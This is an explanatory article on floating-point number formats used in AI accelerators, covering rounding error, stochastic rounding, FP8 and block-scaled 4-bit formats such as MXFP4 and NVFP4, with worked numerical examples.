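# Floating-point arithmetic in AI accelerators: number formats, rounding error and the reliability of training and inference

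## How floating-point numbers work, and the formats from 32 to 8 bits

Computers usually use floating-point arithmetic to calculate with numbers that are not whole. Each format has a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only a finite set of values. When the exact result of a calculation falls between two of these values, the hardware rounds it to one of them. The difference between the exact and rounded results is the rounding error. Scientific programs have traditionally kept this error small by using 64 or 32 bits for every number.

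AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large neural networks, include graphics processors (GPUs) from NVIDIA and AMD and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). These chips can multiply numbers of 16 or 8 bits, and some go down to 4. Shorter numbers speed up the chips and reduce the memory needed to store models, and neural networks tolerate a good deal of error in individual numbers. But rounding can still stall a training run or change a model's answer, depending on how large a number the format can hold, how finely it divides that range, and which way the hardware rounds.

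### Sign, exponent and significand

A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation, in which 3450 becomes 3.45 × 10³. One bit holds the sign, the exponent field holds the scale as a power of two, and the remaining bits hold the number's digits, called the significand or, in many papers, the mantissa. Engineers often name a format after the sizes of its fields. For example, E4M3 has four exponent bits and three stored significand bits, which with the sign bit make eight.

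For most bit patterns the value is

`value = (−1)^s × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^y)`

where s is the sign bit, E is the exponent field read as a whole number, M is the significand field read as a whole number, and y is the number of stored significand bits. The bias is a constant that makes room for negative exponents: 127 in formats with eight exponent bits, 15 with five and 7 with four. The 1 in the last bracket costs no storage. Scientific notation always starts with a nonzero digit, and in binary the only nonzero digit is 1, so the hardware can take it for granted. Ten stored bits therefore give eleven bits of precision.

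Numbers of this kind are normal numbers. They stop some way short of zero, because the exponent field cannot go below its lowest value. To fill the gap, the hardware reads an exponent field of all zeros differently, without the leading 1:

`value = (−1)^s × 2^(1 − bias) × (M / 2^y)`

These are the subnormal numbers, and with M = 0 the formula gives zero. In FP16, the 16-bit format of the IEEE 754 standard, the smallest normal number is 2⁻¹⁴, about 0.00006, and the subnormals continue down to 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006. They are evenly spaced, so the smaller ones have fewer significant digits. Not every chip supports them in every format. According to *BFloat16* (Wang and Kanwar, 2019), Google's TPUs turn subnormal numbers in the company's own 16-bit format into zero.

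IEEE 754 reserves an exponent field of all ones for infinity and for NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as zero divided by zero.

### The number 3.2 in 16 and 8 bits

The number 3.2 equals 1.6 × 2¹. In binary, 1.6 is 1.100110011001…, with the digits 1001 repeating forever, so no binary floating-point format can store 3.2 exactly.

In FP16, the exponent field for 3.2 = 2 × 1.6 is 1 + 15 = 16. The ten stored significand bits hold the 0.6 after the leading 1 as a fraction of 1024. Since 0.6 × 1024 = 614.4 rounds to 614, the stored value is 2 × (1 + 614/1024) = 3.19921875. BF16, Google's 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits and seven stored significand bits. Its exponent field is 1 + 127 = 128, and 0.6 × 128 = 76.8 rounds to 77, so the stored value is 2 × (1 + 77/128) = 3.203125. In E4M3, the exponent field is 1 + 7 = 8, and the fraction is rounded to the nearest eighth. Since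 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 rounds to 5, the stored value is 2 × (1 + 5/8) = 3.25.

| Format | Sign, exponent, significand | Stored value | Error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0 10000 1001100110 | 3.19921875 | −0.00078 | 0.024% |
| BF16 | 0 10000000 1001101 | 3.203125 | +0.0031 | 0.098% |
| E4M3 | 0 1000 101 | 3.25 | +0.05 | 1.6% |

Rounding 3.2 to BF16 gives four times the error of rounding it to FP16, and rounding it to E4M3 gives 64 times the FP16 error. These ratios would differ for another number, because the error depends on where the number falls in the gap between two representable values. The ratio of gap widths is fixed, and BF16's gaps are eight times as wide as FP16's because BF16 has three fewer significand bits.

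### Gaps, unit roundoff and the ends of the range

Representable numbers are evenly spaced between one power of two and the next, and the spacing doubles at each power of two. In E4M3, neighbouring numbers are 0.25 apart between 2 and 4 (3, 3.25, 3.5) and 0.5 apart between 4 and 8. The gaps are much wider for large numbers. Higham's *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* (2020) lists 65280, 65536 and 66048 as consecutive numbers in BF16.

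Because the gaps grow along with the numbers, the relative error stays within a fixed bound. This bound is the unit roundoff, u = 2⁻ᵗ, where t is the precision in bits with the implicit 1 included. Higham (2020), in *What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?*, writes the rule as

`fl(x) = x(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u`

where fl(x) is the number that the hardware stores in place of x. The same bound applies to a single addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or square root in standard arithmetic, since IEEE 754 requires the result that exact calculation followed by one rounding would give. For BF16, t is 8 and u is about 0.4 percent. For E4M3, t is 4 and u is 6.25 percent, so the 1.6 percent error for 3.2 is well inside the bound.

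The rule holds only within the range of normal numbers. The largest finite FP16 number is 65,504, and anything from 65,520 upwards overflows to infinity. Nonzero numbers below the normal range are called subnormals, and their relative error grows as they get smaller. Values too small even for subnormals underflow to zero, which in FP16 happens to everything smaller than 2⁻²⁵. Overflow is usually easier to notice than underflow, because infinities and NaNs spread through the rest of the calculation, while a zero caused by underflow looks like any other zero.

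Implementations of the same format can handle overflow differently. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats with test values, gives the example of converting 1000 to E4M3, whose largest value is 448. An implementation that follows AMD's convention stores 448, while the ml_dtypes library, which follows the convention of Google's TPUs and their JAX software, returns NaN. The industry specification permits both, so a program that runs without trouble on one system could produce NaNs on another.

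### Three ways to round

Rounding to nearest is the default in almost all arithmetic. The hardware takes the closer of the two neighbours, or the one whose last bit is zero if the number lies exactly halfway between them. This tie rule, called "ties to even", keeps halfway cases from all being rounded in the same direction.

Truncation is simpler than rounding to nearest, since the hardware just drops the bits that do not fit. Truncated to BF16, 3.2 becomes 3.1875, with four times the error of rounding to nearest. The direction of the error matters more than its size, because truncation can make positive numbers smaller but never larger, so the errors add up. An average error in one direction is called a rounding bias. In a sum of thousands of terms, a small bias can outweigh much larger errors that occur in both directions and partly cancel. Software at first converted FP32 numbers to BF16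 by truncation, dropping the lower 16 bits. TPUs now round to nearest in this conversion.

Stochastic rounding rounds a number to one of its two neighbours at random, with the closer one more likely. If 3.2 has to become a whole number, it becomes 3 four times in five and 4 once in five, so the average is the true value, 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2. In E4M3, where the neighbours are 3 and 3.25, 3.2 lies four fifths of the way up and becomes 3.25 four times in five. A single stochastic rounding can be worse than rounding to nearest, because its error can be up to a whole gap instead of half a gap. Stochastic rounding helps when many roundings go into one result, because the errors tend to cancel.

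*What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with π. Rounding π to the nearest three-decimal number always gives 3.142, which is about 0.00041 too high, so the sum of a thousand copies is about 0.41 too high. Stochastic rounding gives 3.142 about 59 percent of the time and 3.141 otherwise, so the sum of a thousand copies is typically off by only about 0.016, in either direction. The paper reports that the worst-case error of a sum of n terms grows in proportion to n with rounding to nearest and, with high probability, in proportion to √n with stochastic rounding.

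The difference is clearest when a small number is added to a large running total. Suppose a program counts in BF16 by repeatedly adding 1. Between 256 and 512, the representable numbers are 2 apart, so 257 falls halfway between 256 and 258. The tie rule rounds it to 256, and the counter stays there. Numerical analysts call this stagnation. Higham's *What Is Stochastic Rounding?* (2020) traces the observation to Huskey and Hartree, who encountered it in 1949 while solving differential equations on the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Higham's test multiplied pairs of long random vectors of positive numbers in FP16 and added up the products. With rounding to nearest, the relative error quickly reached 1, meaning that nearly the whole sum was missing. Stochastic rounding avoids stagnation. In the counter example, it rounds 257 to 258 half of the time and to 256 otherwise, which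 is correct on average.

The idea of random rounding dates back to at least 1951, but hardware support came late because every rounding needs a random number. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 GPUs, AMD's MI300 series, Graphcore's processors and Google's Ironwood TPU now offer it. The random numbers on these chips have a limited number of bits, so the probabilities are slightly off, which can bring back a small bias. According to El Arar and colleagues, AMD's MI300 uses 20 random bits to convert an FP32 number to E4M3, while NVIDIA's chips use at most 16. The two could therefore round the same number differently, even with the same stream of random numbers.

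### The order of addition changes the result

In ordinary arithmetic the grouping of a sum makes no difference: (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). Mathematicians call this associativity, and floating-point addition does not have it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows the failure with two lines of Python:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1

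The number 1e20 is a one followed by twenty zeros. Python uses 64-bit floating-point numbers, and even these are 16,384 apart near 1e20. Adding 0.1 to 1e20 therefore returns 1e20 unchanged, and subtracting 1e20 then gives 0. If the two large numbers are grouped so that they cancel first, the result is 0.1.

When two numbers are closer in size, adding them can lose part of the smaller one instead of all of it. For example, a decimal format with three significant digits rounds 1230 + 23.4 = 1253.4 to 1250, as if 23.4 were 20. The digits lost depend on the running total, and therefore on the order of the terms. Thinking Machines, an AI company, took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001 and 0.0000000001, together with their negatives), summed them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results, all within about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ of zero.

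Errors of that size matter to almost nobody, but they are trillions of times larger with 8 or 11 bits of precision instead of 53. Rounding to nearest is deterministic, so a program that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same sum each time, down to the last bit, but adding them in a different order can give a different sum.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of layers, each with a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A layer multiplies its matrix by the list of numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple function to each result (one common choice turns negative numbers into zero), and passes the new list on. The numbers in these lists are called activations.

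Nearly all of the chip's work is matrix multiplication, which consists of dot products. For a dot product, the chip takes two lists of equal length, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. If the lists have 4,096 entries, each output number is a sum of 4,096 products. In long sums like these, stagnation, bias and the order of addition noticeably affect the result.

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. During training, the program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes the loss, a number that is low when the model gave the right token a high probability. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each weight,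 which is how quickly the loss would change if that weight changed. This is also mostly matrix multiplication. Finally, the weight update moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A large training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

The steps do not all need the same precision. If a BF16 weight is 1.0 and an update should lower it by 0.001, the result rounds back to 1.0, because the next BF16 number below 1.0 is about 0.996. If every later update is equally small, the weight never changes. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (Kalamkar, Mudigere et al., 2019) describes the usual remedy. Matrix multiplications take BF16 inputs and add up the products in FP32. The program applies weight updates to a separate FP32 copy of the weights, then makes a new BF16 copy from it for the next forward pass. Using different formats within one computation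 is called mixed precision.

A trained language model generates text one token at a time. Each forward pass computes probabilities for the next token. The program samples a token from these probabilities or takes the most likely one, adds the chosen token to the text, and runs the model again. In training, the whole text already exists, so the program can process all of its tokens in parallel. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this difference as one reason why training and inference programs compute slightly different numbers from the same weights.

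A kernel is a program that runs on the chip and carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, by dividing it among the chip's many cores. To add 100 numbers, for instance, a kernel may have five cores add 20 numbers each and then combine the five partial sums. This groups the numbers differently from adding all 100 in a row, so the last digits of the result may differ. Kernels usually work on a batch, a group of inputs that go through the network together, which is efficient because the chip can load a weight from memory once and use it for every input in the batch. Many kernels choose how to split their sums according to the batch size, so the result for one input can depend on how many others are in its batch.

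### Why fewer bits save time

The first saving is in memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 280 gigabytes in FP32, 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format and 70 in an 8-bit format. This size determines how many chips are needed to hold the model. It also affects speed, because a chip has to move the numbers from memory to its cores before it can calculate with them. For many operations this transfer takes longer than the arithmetic, so halving the bits roughly halves the time. This is especially true when a model generates text for a few users at a time, because it has to reread its weights for every token.

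A shorter significand also saves circuitry, because the area of a hardware multiplier grows with the square of the significand's width. Wang and Kanwar, who worked on TPUs at Google, estimate that a BF16 multiplier takes about half the silicon area of an FP16 multiplier and an eighth of that of an FP32 multiplier. A chip of a given size can therefore have many more of them.

According to NVIDIA, the matrix units in its A100 GPU process 16-bit numbers 16 times as fast as the chip's ordinary cores process FP32 numbers. Whole programs speed up by much less because they also spend time on memory transfers and on operations other than matrix multiplication. When Google converted most of its reference models for TPUs to mixed precision with BF16, they ran 4 to 47 percent faster, and about 14 percent faster on average.

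### Six formats, and the trade of range against precision

In a format with a fixed number of bits, adding a bit to the exponent means taking one from the significand. An extra exponent bit roughly squares the ratio of the largest number to the smallest positive number, while an extra significand bit halves the gaps between neighboring numbers. In *TensorFloat-32 in the A100 GPU Accelerates AI Training, HPC up to 20x*, Kharya compares a format to a ruler, where the exponent determines the ruler's length and the significand determines how fine its lines are.

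The table lists the six formats in common use from 32 down to 8 bits. The precisions and ranges come from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025), which lists them for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

| Format | Bits (sign + exponent + significand) | Unit roundoff | Smallest normal number | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 (1 + 8 + 23) | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.00000006 | 2⁻¹²⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.40 × 10³⁸ |
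| TF32 | 19 (1 + 8 + 10) | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005 | 2⁻¹²⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.40 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 (1 + 5 + 10) | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005 | 2⁻¹⁴ ≈ 0.00006 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 (1 + 8 + 7) | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.004 | 2⁻¹²⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.39 × 10³⁸ |
| E5M2 | 8 (1 + 5 + 2) | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 2⁻¹⁴ ≈ 0.00006 | 57,344 |
| E4M3 | 8 (1 + 4 + 3) | 2⁻⁴ = 0.0625 | 2⁻⁶ ≈ 0.016 | 448 |

FP32, the "single precision" format of the 1985 IEEE 754 standard, was the normal format for neural networks until the late 2010s. NVIDIA and Microsoft defined FP16 in 2002 for a graphics programming language, NVIDIA built it into a graphics chip the same year, and IEEE 754 adopted a 16-bit format of this kind in 2008. FP16's eleven bits of precision are ample for most of what a neural network does, but its narrow range is more of a problem. Many gradients are so small that they underflow to zero, and the network stops learning from them. The standard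 remedy, loss scaling, is to multiply the loss by a large constant before the backward pass, which enlarges all the gradients, and to divide the gradients by the same constant before the weight update. Someone has to find a suitable constant, or the software has to keep adjusting it.

BF16 removes the problem by keeping the eight exponent bits of FP32. The name is short for "brain floating point", after the research group Google Brain. Google's engineers first used the format to shrink the data that computers sent to one another during training, in the software systems DistBelief and TensorFlow, and then built it into the second generation of TPUs, which appeared in 2017. Their reason for spending so many bits on the exponent was practical experience: by the account of Wang and Kanwar, years of work with neural networks at Google had taught them that cutting exponent bits does far more harm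 than cutting significand bits. A BF16 number is the upper half of an FP32 number, so conversion is easy and almost never overflows. (It still can, because the very largest FP32 numbers lie above the largest BF16 number.)

Kalamkar and colleagues, at Intel and Facebook, tested the claim on image, speech, translation and recommendation models. They emulated BF16 on FP32 hardware by rounding off the lower 16 bits, and kept all the FP32 training settings. The image classifier ResNet-50 reached the same accuracy in both formats, and the older AlexNet reached 57.2 percent with BF16 against 57.4 percent with FP32. These models are small by present standards, but BF16 also became the default for training large language models once NVIDIA supported it, starting with the Ampere generation in 2020. The precision that BF16 gives up sometimes matters, however. Qi and colleagues found that in reinforcement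 learning, where one program generates text and another learns from it, BF16's coarser rounding makes the two programs' results diverge, and that returning to FP16 largely fixes this.

TF32, also new with Ampere, combines the range of FP32 with the precision of FP16. It is used for calculation, not storage. The matrix unit takes FP32 inputs, rounds each significand to ten stored bits, multiplies the rounded numbers, and adds up the products in FP32. The numbers still take up 32 bits in memory, so TF32 speeds up the arithmetic but doesn't reduce memory traffic. On the A100 it runs at half the rate of the 16-bit formats. It is attractive because programs written for FP32 can use it without changes.

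At 8 bits, no single format offers a good compromise between range and precision. The number 3.2 becomes 3.25 in E4M3 and 3 in E5M2, an error of more than 6 percent in the second case. But the largest number in E5M2 is nearly four billion times the smallest positive one, while in E4M3 the ratio is only about 230,000. Gradients vary so much in size that they need E5M2's wider range, while weights and activations vary less and benefit more from E4M3's extra significand bit. *Efficient Post-training Quantization with FP8 Formats* (2023) traces how researchers arrived at the pair. Wang and colleagues (2018) and Mellempudi and colleagues (2019) trained networks with E5M2 alone, and Sun and colleagues (2019) proposed combining it with E4M3. In 2022, NVIDIA, Arm and Intel published a joint specification, *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues), which recommends E4M3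 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients.

The two variants also treat special values differently. E5M2 follows IEEE 754 and is effectively FP16 with a shorter significand. Under the same rules, E4M3's largest value would be 240, because infinity and NaN would take up the whole top exponent. Micikevicius and colleagues therefore dropped infinity and kept a single NaN pattern for each sign, which made room for seven more magnitudes, from 256 to 448. They could have added one more, 480, by using one NaN and one zero instead of IEEE's positive and negative versions of each. They decided against it because that would have broken the symmetry between positive and negative bit patterns, which some software relies on, for example to sort floating-point numbers with integer operations.

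The Open Compute Project, an industry body, has since standardized both variants. The standard specifies the number formats but not the arithmetic, as Khattak and Mikaitis point out, so chips from two vendors can compute different matrix products from identical E4M3 numbers.

Even with two variants, 8 bits are too few to cover all the numbers in a network directly. Micikevicius and colleagues converted a language model with 1.3 billion weights from BF16 to E4M3 and tried different exponent biases, which shift the format's range up or down. When they converted only the inputs of matrix multiplications, several biases worked as well as BF16. When they also converted the values that bypass the matrix multiplications and pass directly from layer to layer, no single bias was good enough. With the standard bias of 7, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 10.19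 to 12.59. Their specification therefore keeps the bias fixed and leaves the adjustment to software, which gives each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one weight matrix) its own scale factor. The software multiplies the tensor by this factor before the conversion, so that its largest entry is near the top of the format's range, and divides by the factor afterwards.

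## Formats in which a block of numbers shares a scale

A single scale factor is often enough for an 8-bit tensor, but the usual 4-bit format has too little range for that, because its largest number is only 12 times its smallest positive one. If a whole weight matrix shared one scale in 4 bits, its largest entry would determine the scale and many smaller entries would round to zero. Chips that calculate with 4-bit numbers therefore use block-scaled formats, in which each small group of numbers has its own scale factor. Converting numbers to such a format, or to any format with fewer bits, is called quantization.

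### The eight magnitudes of a 4-bit number

The usual 4-bit format is E2M1, with an exponent bias of 1. An exponent field of 0 gives 0 and the subnormal 0.5, a field of 1 gives 1 and 1.5, a field of 2 gives 2 and 3, and a field of 3 gives 4 and 6. These eight magnitudes and their negatives use all sixteen bit patterns, so E2M1 has no infinity or NaN. Conversion software normally changes anything above 6 to 6, a practice called clamping or saturation.

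The gaps between representable values are 0.5 wide up to 2, 1 wide between 2 and 4, and 2 wide between 4 and 6. Rounding 3.2 to 3 gives an error of 6 percent. Rounding 5 to either 4 or 6 gives an error of 20 percent, because 5 lies in the middle of the widest gap.

### Scaling a block, step by step

To store a block of numbers, the software or the chip goes through these steps:

1. Find the largest magnitude in the block.
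2. Divide it by the largest number in the 4-bit format, 6. The result is the ideal scale.
3. Round the scale to the format in which the chip stores scales.
4. Divide every number in the block by the rounded scale.
5. Round each quotient to the nearest E2M1 number, clamping anything above 6.
6. Store the 4-bit numbers and the scale.

Multiplying each 4-bit number by the scale gives back an approximation of the original. In a matrix multiplication the chip does not need to do this number by number, because all the numbers in a block have the same scale and the scales can move outside the sum:

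`Σ (X_A × a_i) × (X_B × b_i) = X_A × X_B × Σ (a_i × b_i)`

Here a_i and b_i are the 4-bit numbers in two blocks, and X_A and X_B are the blocks' scales. The matrix unit multiplies the 4-bit numbers directly, adds up the products, and applies the two scales once per block.

### MXFP8, MXFP4 and NVFP4

In 2023, AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm agreed on a family of block-scaled formats, which Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues set out in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (2023). The Open Compute Project, which had already standardized the two 8-bit formats, published the specification. In every MX format, a block of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scale. The scale is stored in E8M0, which has eight exponent bits and no sign or significand, so it is always a power of two, from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷. One bit pattern stands for NaN, and if the scale is NaN, so is every number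 in the block.

Each format's name is "MX" followed by the type of its elements, the individual numbers in the block. MXFP8 has E4M3 or E5M2 elements, and MXFP4 has E2M1 elements. There is also a 6-bit format with E3M2 or E2M3 elements, and an 8-bit integer format. A chip can support any subset of these and still comply with the standard.

NVIDIA introduced its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, with its Blackwell chips. NVFP4 keeps the E2M1 elements but uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale in E4M3, whose three significand bits allow scales between the powers of two. It also has one FP32 scale for the entire tensor.

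The storage cost per number is the size of an element plus its share of the scale:

| Format | Elements | Block size | Block scale | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | E4M3 or E5M2 | 32 | E8M0 | 8 + 8/32 = 8.25 |
| MXFP4 | E2M1 | 32 | E8M0 | 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | E2M1 | 16 | E4M3 | 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 |

NVFP4's tensor scale adds 32 bits to a tensor that may have millions of entries, which is too little to affect the figures in the table. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 37 gigabytes in MXFP4 and 39 in NVFP4, compared with 140 in BF16.

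According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), both 4-bit formats run at four times the speed of BF16 on the company's GB200 chips and six times on the GB300. MXFP8 and the 6-bit formats run at twice the speed of BF16 on both chips, so the 6-bit formats save memory compared with MXFP8 but no calculation time. A program can mix the formats. In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* described a training run that used NVFP4 in part of the forward pass and MXFP8 in the backward pass.

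Power-of-two scales need simpler hardware than E4M3 scales, because multiplying by a power of two only requires adding to an exponent, while an E4M3 scale requires a full multiplication. *MFSA* (2026), an experimental matrix unit for the MX formats, needed 11.8 percent more circuit area to support NVFP4 as well, compared with 25.1 percent more for a more obvious design.

### One block in three formats

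Suppose a block contains 13, 10, 5 and 0.4, with the rest zeros, and that NVFP4's tensor scale is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

For MXFP4, the standard has its own version of steps 2 and 3. It divides the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's maximum by the largest power of two that E2M1 can represent, which here gives a scale of 8/4 = 2. For NVFP4, the ideal scale is 13/6 ≈ 2.17. This lies between the E4M3 numbers 2 and 2.25 and rounds to 2.25, which is closer.

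| | 13 | 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4: divided by 2 | 6.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Rounded to E2M1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| NVFP4: divided by 2.25 | 5.78 | 4.44 | 2.22 | 0.18 |
| Rounded to E2M1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 2.25 | 13.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |

In the MXFP4 rows, 6.5 exceeds the E2M1 maximum and becomes 6. Both 5 and 2.5 lie halfway between two E2M1 numbers, so the tie rule rounds them to 4 and 2, whose last bits are zero. The mean squared error over the four numbers is 1.54 in MXFP4 and 0.42 in NVFP4. The 4-bit numbers are the same in both formats, so the whole difference comes from the scale.

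MXFP8 represents this block with little error. With E4M3 elements, the scale is 8/256 = 1/32, and the stored values are 13, 10, 5 and 0.40625.

A power-of-two scale can be far from ideal, and the standard permits more than one way to choose it. Under the rule above, the scaled maximum can be almost 8, and clamping it to 6 makes it almost 25 percent too small. This error is always toward zero, so it is a rounding bias. Clamped values had caused problems in MXFP8 training, so NVIDIA avoids clamping by dividing the block's maximum by 6 and rounding the result up to the next power of two. If the largest number in an MXFP4 block is 15, it is stored as 12 under the standard's rule and as 16 under NVIDIA's.

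Rounding the scale up can leave the largest values in the format unused. If the block's maximum is slightly above 3, the ideal scale is slightly above 0.5 and rounds up to 1. The maximum is then stored as 3, and no number in the block uses 4 or 6. With an E4M3 scale, the scaled maximum is nearly always close to 6.

### What an outlier does to its neighbours

Both 4-bit formats round the 0.4 in the example block to zero because the block also contains 13. A scaled number of 0.25 or less rounds to zero, so NVFP4 loses any number smaller than about 1/24 of the largest in its block. If 0.4 were the largest number in its block, NVFP4 would store it as 0.42.

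An outlier is a number much larger than its neighbours. If the 13 were 130, the NVFP4 scale would be 22 and the stored values 132, 11, 0 and 0. The outlier would be off by less than 2 percent, but the 5 would be rounded to 0. The main argument for small blocks is that an outlier can affect fewer numbers, only 15 others in NVFP4, compared with 31 in MXFP4 and every other number in a tensor that has a single scale.

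Rounding error in large values can hurt a model more than the loss of small ones. Cook, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Four Over Six*, simulated NVFP4 on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, keeping either the scales or the elements in high precision. Keeping the scales exact made little difference, but keeping the elements exact restored the model's performance completely. They then varied which elements they rounded, and found that rounding scaled values near 5 caused most of the performance loss. Rounding values near 2.5 and 3.5 caused smaller losses. All three numbers are midpoints between adjacent values that the element format can represent.

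That experiment covered the weights and activations of a finished model, but gradients seem to be more sensitive to lost values. Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) write in *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* that outliers are a central source of instability in 4-bit training because they push many small gradients in their blocks to zero.

### Why NVFP4 has a second scale

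E4M3 scales are more finely spaced than powers of two but cover a much smaller range, with positive values from 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002) to 448. If the largest number in a block is below about 0.006, the block's scale rounds to zero. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) points out that the whole block then becomes zero.

Numbers this small are common. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs*, found that most weights in Alibaba's language model Qwen3-8B lie between 2⁻⁹ and 2⁻⁵, or about 0.002 and 0.03.

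The tensor scale solves this by moving all the block scales into E4M3's range. Before the conversion, the software multiplies the tensor by

`6 × 448 / (largest magnitude in the tensor)`

The program first multiplies the whole tensor by a factor chosen so that the block with the largest number gets a scale of exactly 448. The other blocks get smaller scales. After the matrix multiplication, the program divides the result by the same factor. If 13 were the largest number in its tensor, NVFP4 would store it almost exactly instead of as 13.5.

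Computing the extra scale takes time because the software has to read the whole tensor twice, once to find the maximum and again to convert the numbers. NVIDIA notes that a separate FP32 scale for each row or smaller section would avoid the extra read from memory.

### Four Over Six and other ways to choose the scale

When the largest number in a block is scaled to 6, the next value down is 4, so the block cannot represent anything between two thirds of its maximum and the maximum. Cook and colleagues, at MIT and NVIDIA, found that it often helps to use a larger scale, which maps the largest number to 4 instead. The next value down is then 3, three quarters of the maximum. The block can no longer use the value 6, but its remaining values are more evenly spaced.

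One of the paper's examples is a block with the numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40. The standard method scales the largest number to 6, so the scale is 40/6, which rounds to 6.5, and the stored values are 9.75, 19.5, 26 and 39. Scaling the largest number to 4 instead gives a scale of 10, and all four numbers are exact. For the block 15, 30, 120 and 180, a maximum of 6 works better. It gives a scale of 30 and no error, while a maximum of 4 gives a scale of 44 and turns both 15 and 30 into 22.

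Scaling the largest value in every block to 4 instead of 6 makes models worse, probably because the ratio of the largest value to the smallest nonzero value falls from 12 to 8. On Qwen3-32B, perplexity rose from 9.85 to 10.57, compared with 9.34 in BF16. Four Over Six therefore converts each block both ways and keeps the version with the smaller mean squared error. For the block with 13, 10, 5 and 0.4, scaling to 4 gives a scale of 13/4 = 3.25, which E4M3 can store exactly. The result is 13, 9.75, 4.875 and 0, so the 0.4 is still lost, but the mean squared error falls from 0.42 to 0.06.

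Switching from 6 to 4 makes a block's scale 1.5 times as large, and 1.5 × 448 = 672 is too large for E4M3. Cook and colleagues therefore also replace 448 with 256 in the formula for the tensor scale, since E4M3 can represent 1.5 × 256 = 384 exactly.

The measured gains are moderate. In a trial training run on a trillion tokens, the method closed 22.3 percent of the gap in loss to BF16. For models converted after training, the effect depends on the rest of the procedure. With plain rounding, the perplexity of the 8-billion-weight Llama model fell from 8.43 to 8.30, compared with 7.54 in BF16, but Qwen3-1.7B's rose from 23.06 to 23.60. Cook and colleagues also combined it with three established techniques that adjust a model to reduce the damage from rounding. The method closed 19.9 percent of the perplexity gap to BF16 with AWQ and 5.3 percent with SmoothQuant, but widened the gap by an average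 of 34.6 percent with GPTQ. They expect a version of GPTQ that accounts for the choice of scale to do better.

The second conversion adds less than 15 percent to quantization time. This overhead matters because Blackwell's matrix units need both inputs in NVFP4. A program can convert a finished model's weights in advance, but it has to convert the activations while the model runs.

Four Over Six chooses between two scales for each block. In *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!*, Gupta, Prairie and colleagues (2026) tried many more, from two E4M3 steps below the standard scale to six above it. Using the best scale for each block cut NVFP4's mean squared error by 27 percent on random test data. The best scales formed two clusters, one near the standard scale and one four or five steps higher, which is about 1.5 times as large. These clusters correspond to scaling the block's largest value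 to 6 and to 4, so the search largely confirms that the two options in Four Over Six are the ones that matter. Scaling the largest value to 3 doesn't produce a third cluster, because halving the scale turns 3 into 6 and can only reduce the error. The full search made the conversion take 1.74 times as long.

MXFP4 gains much less from such methods because its scales are a factor of two apart, so no scale is 1.5 times another. The search reduced its error by only 8 percent. *MixFP4* (2026) proposes encoding each NVFP4 block with either E2M1 elements or E1M2 elements, whose values are evenly spaced.

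### Huawei's HiFloat formats

Huawei, which makes the Ascend AI chips, has developed formats that divide up the bits differently. Its 8-bit format, HiFloat8 or HiF8, has no block scale. In *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed it to replace both E4M3 and E5M2 by letting the size of the exponent field vary from number to number. After the sign bit comes a "dot field" of two to four bits, which indicates how many exponent bits follow. The remaining bits hold the significand.

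In HiF8, numbers near 1 need few exponent bits, which leaves room for three significand bits, as in E4M3. Numbers further from 1 have two, and the largest and smallest normal numbers have one. HiF8 rounds 3.2 to 3.25, as E4M3 does, and rounds 1000, which is too large for E4M3, to 1024. Including subnormal numbers, HiF8 covers 38 powers of two, compared with 18 for E4M3, 32 for E5M2 and 40 for FP16.

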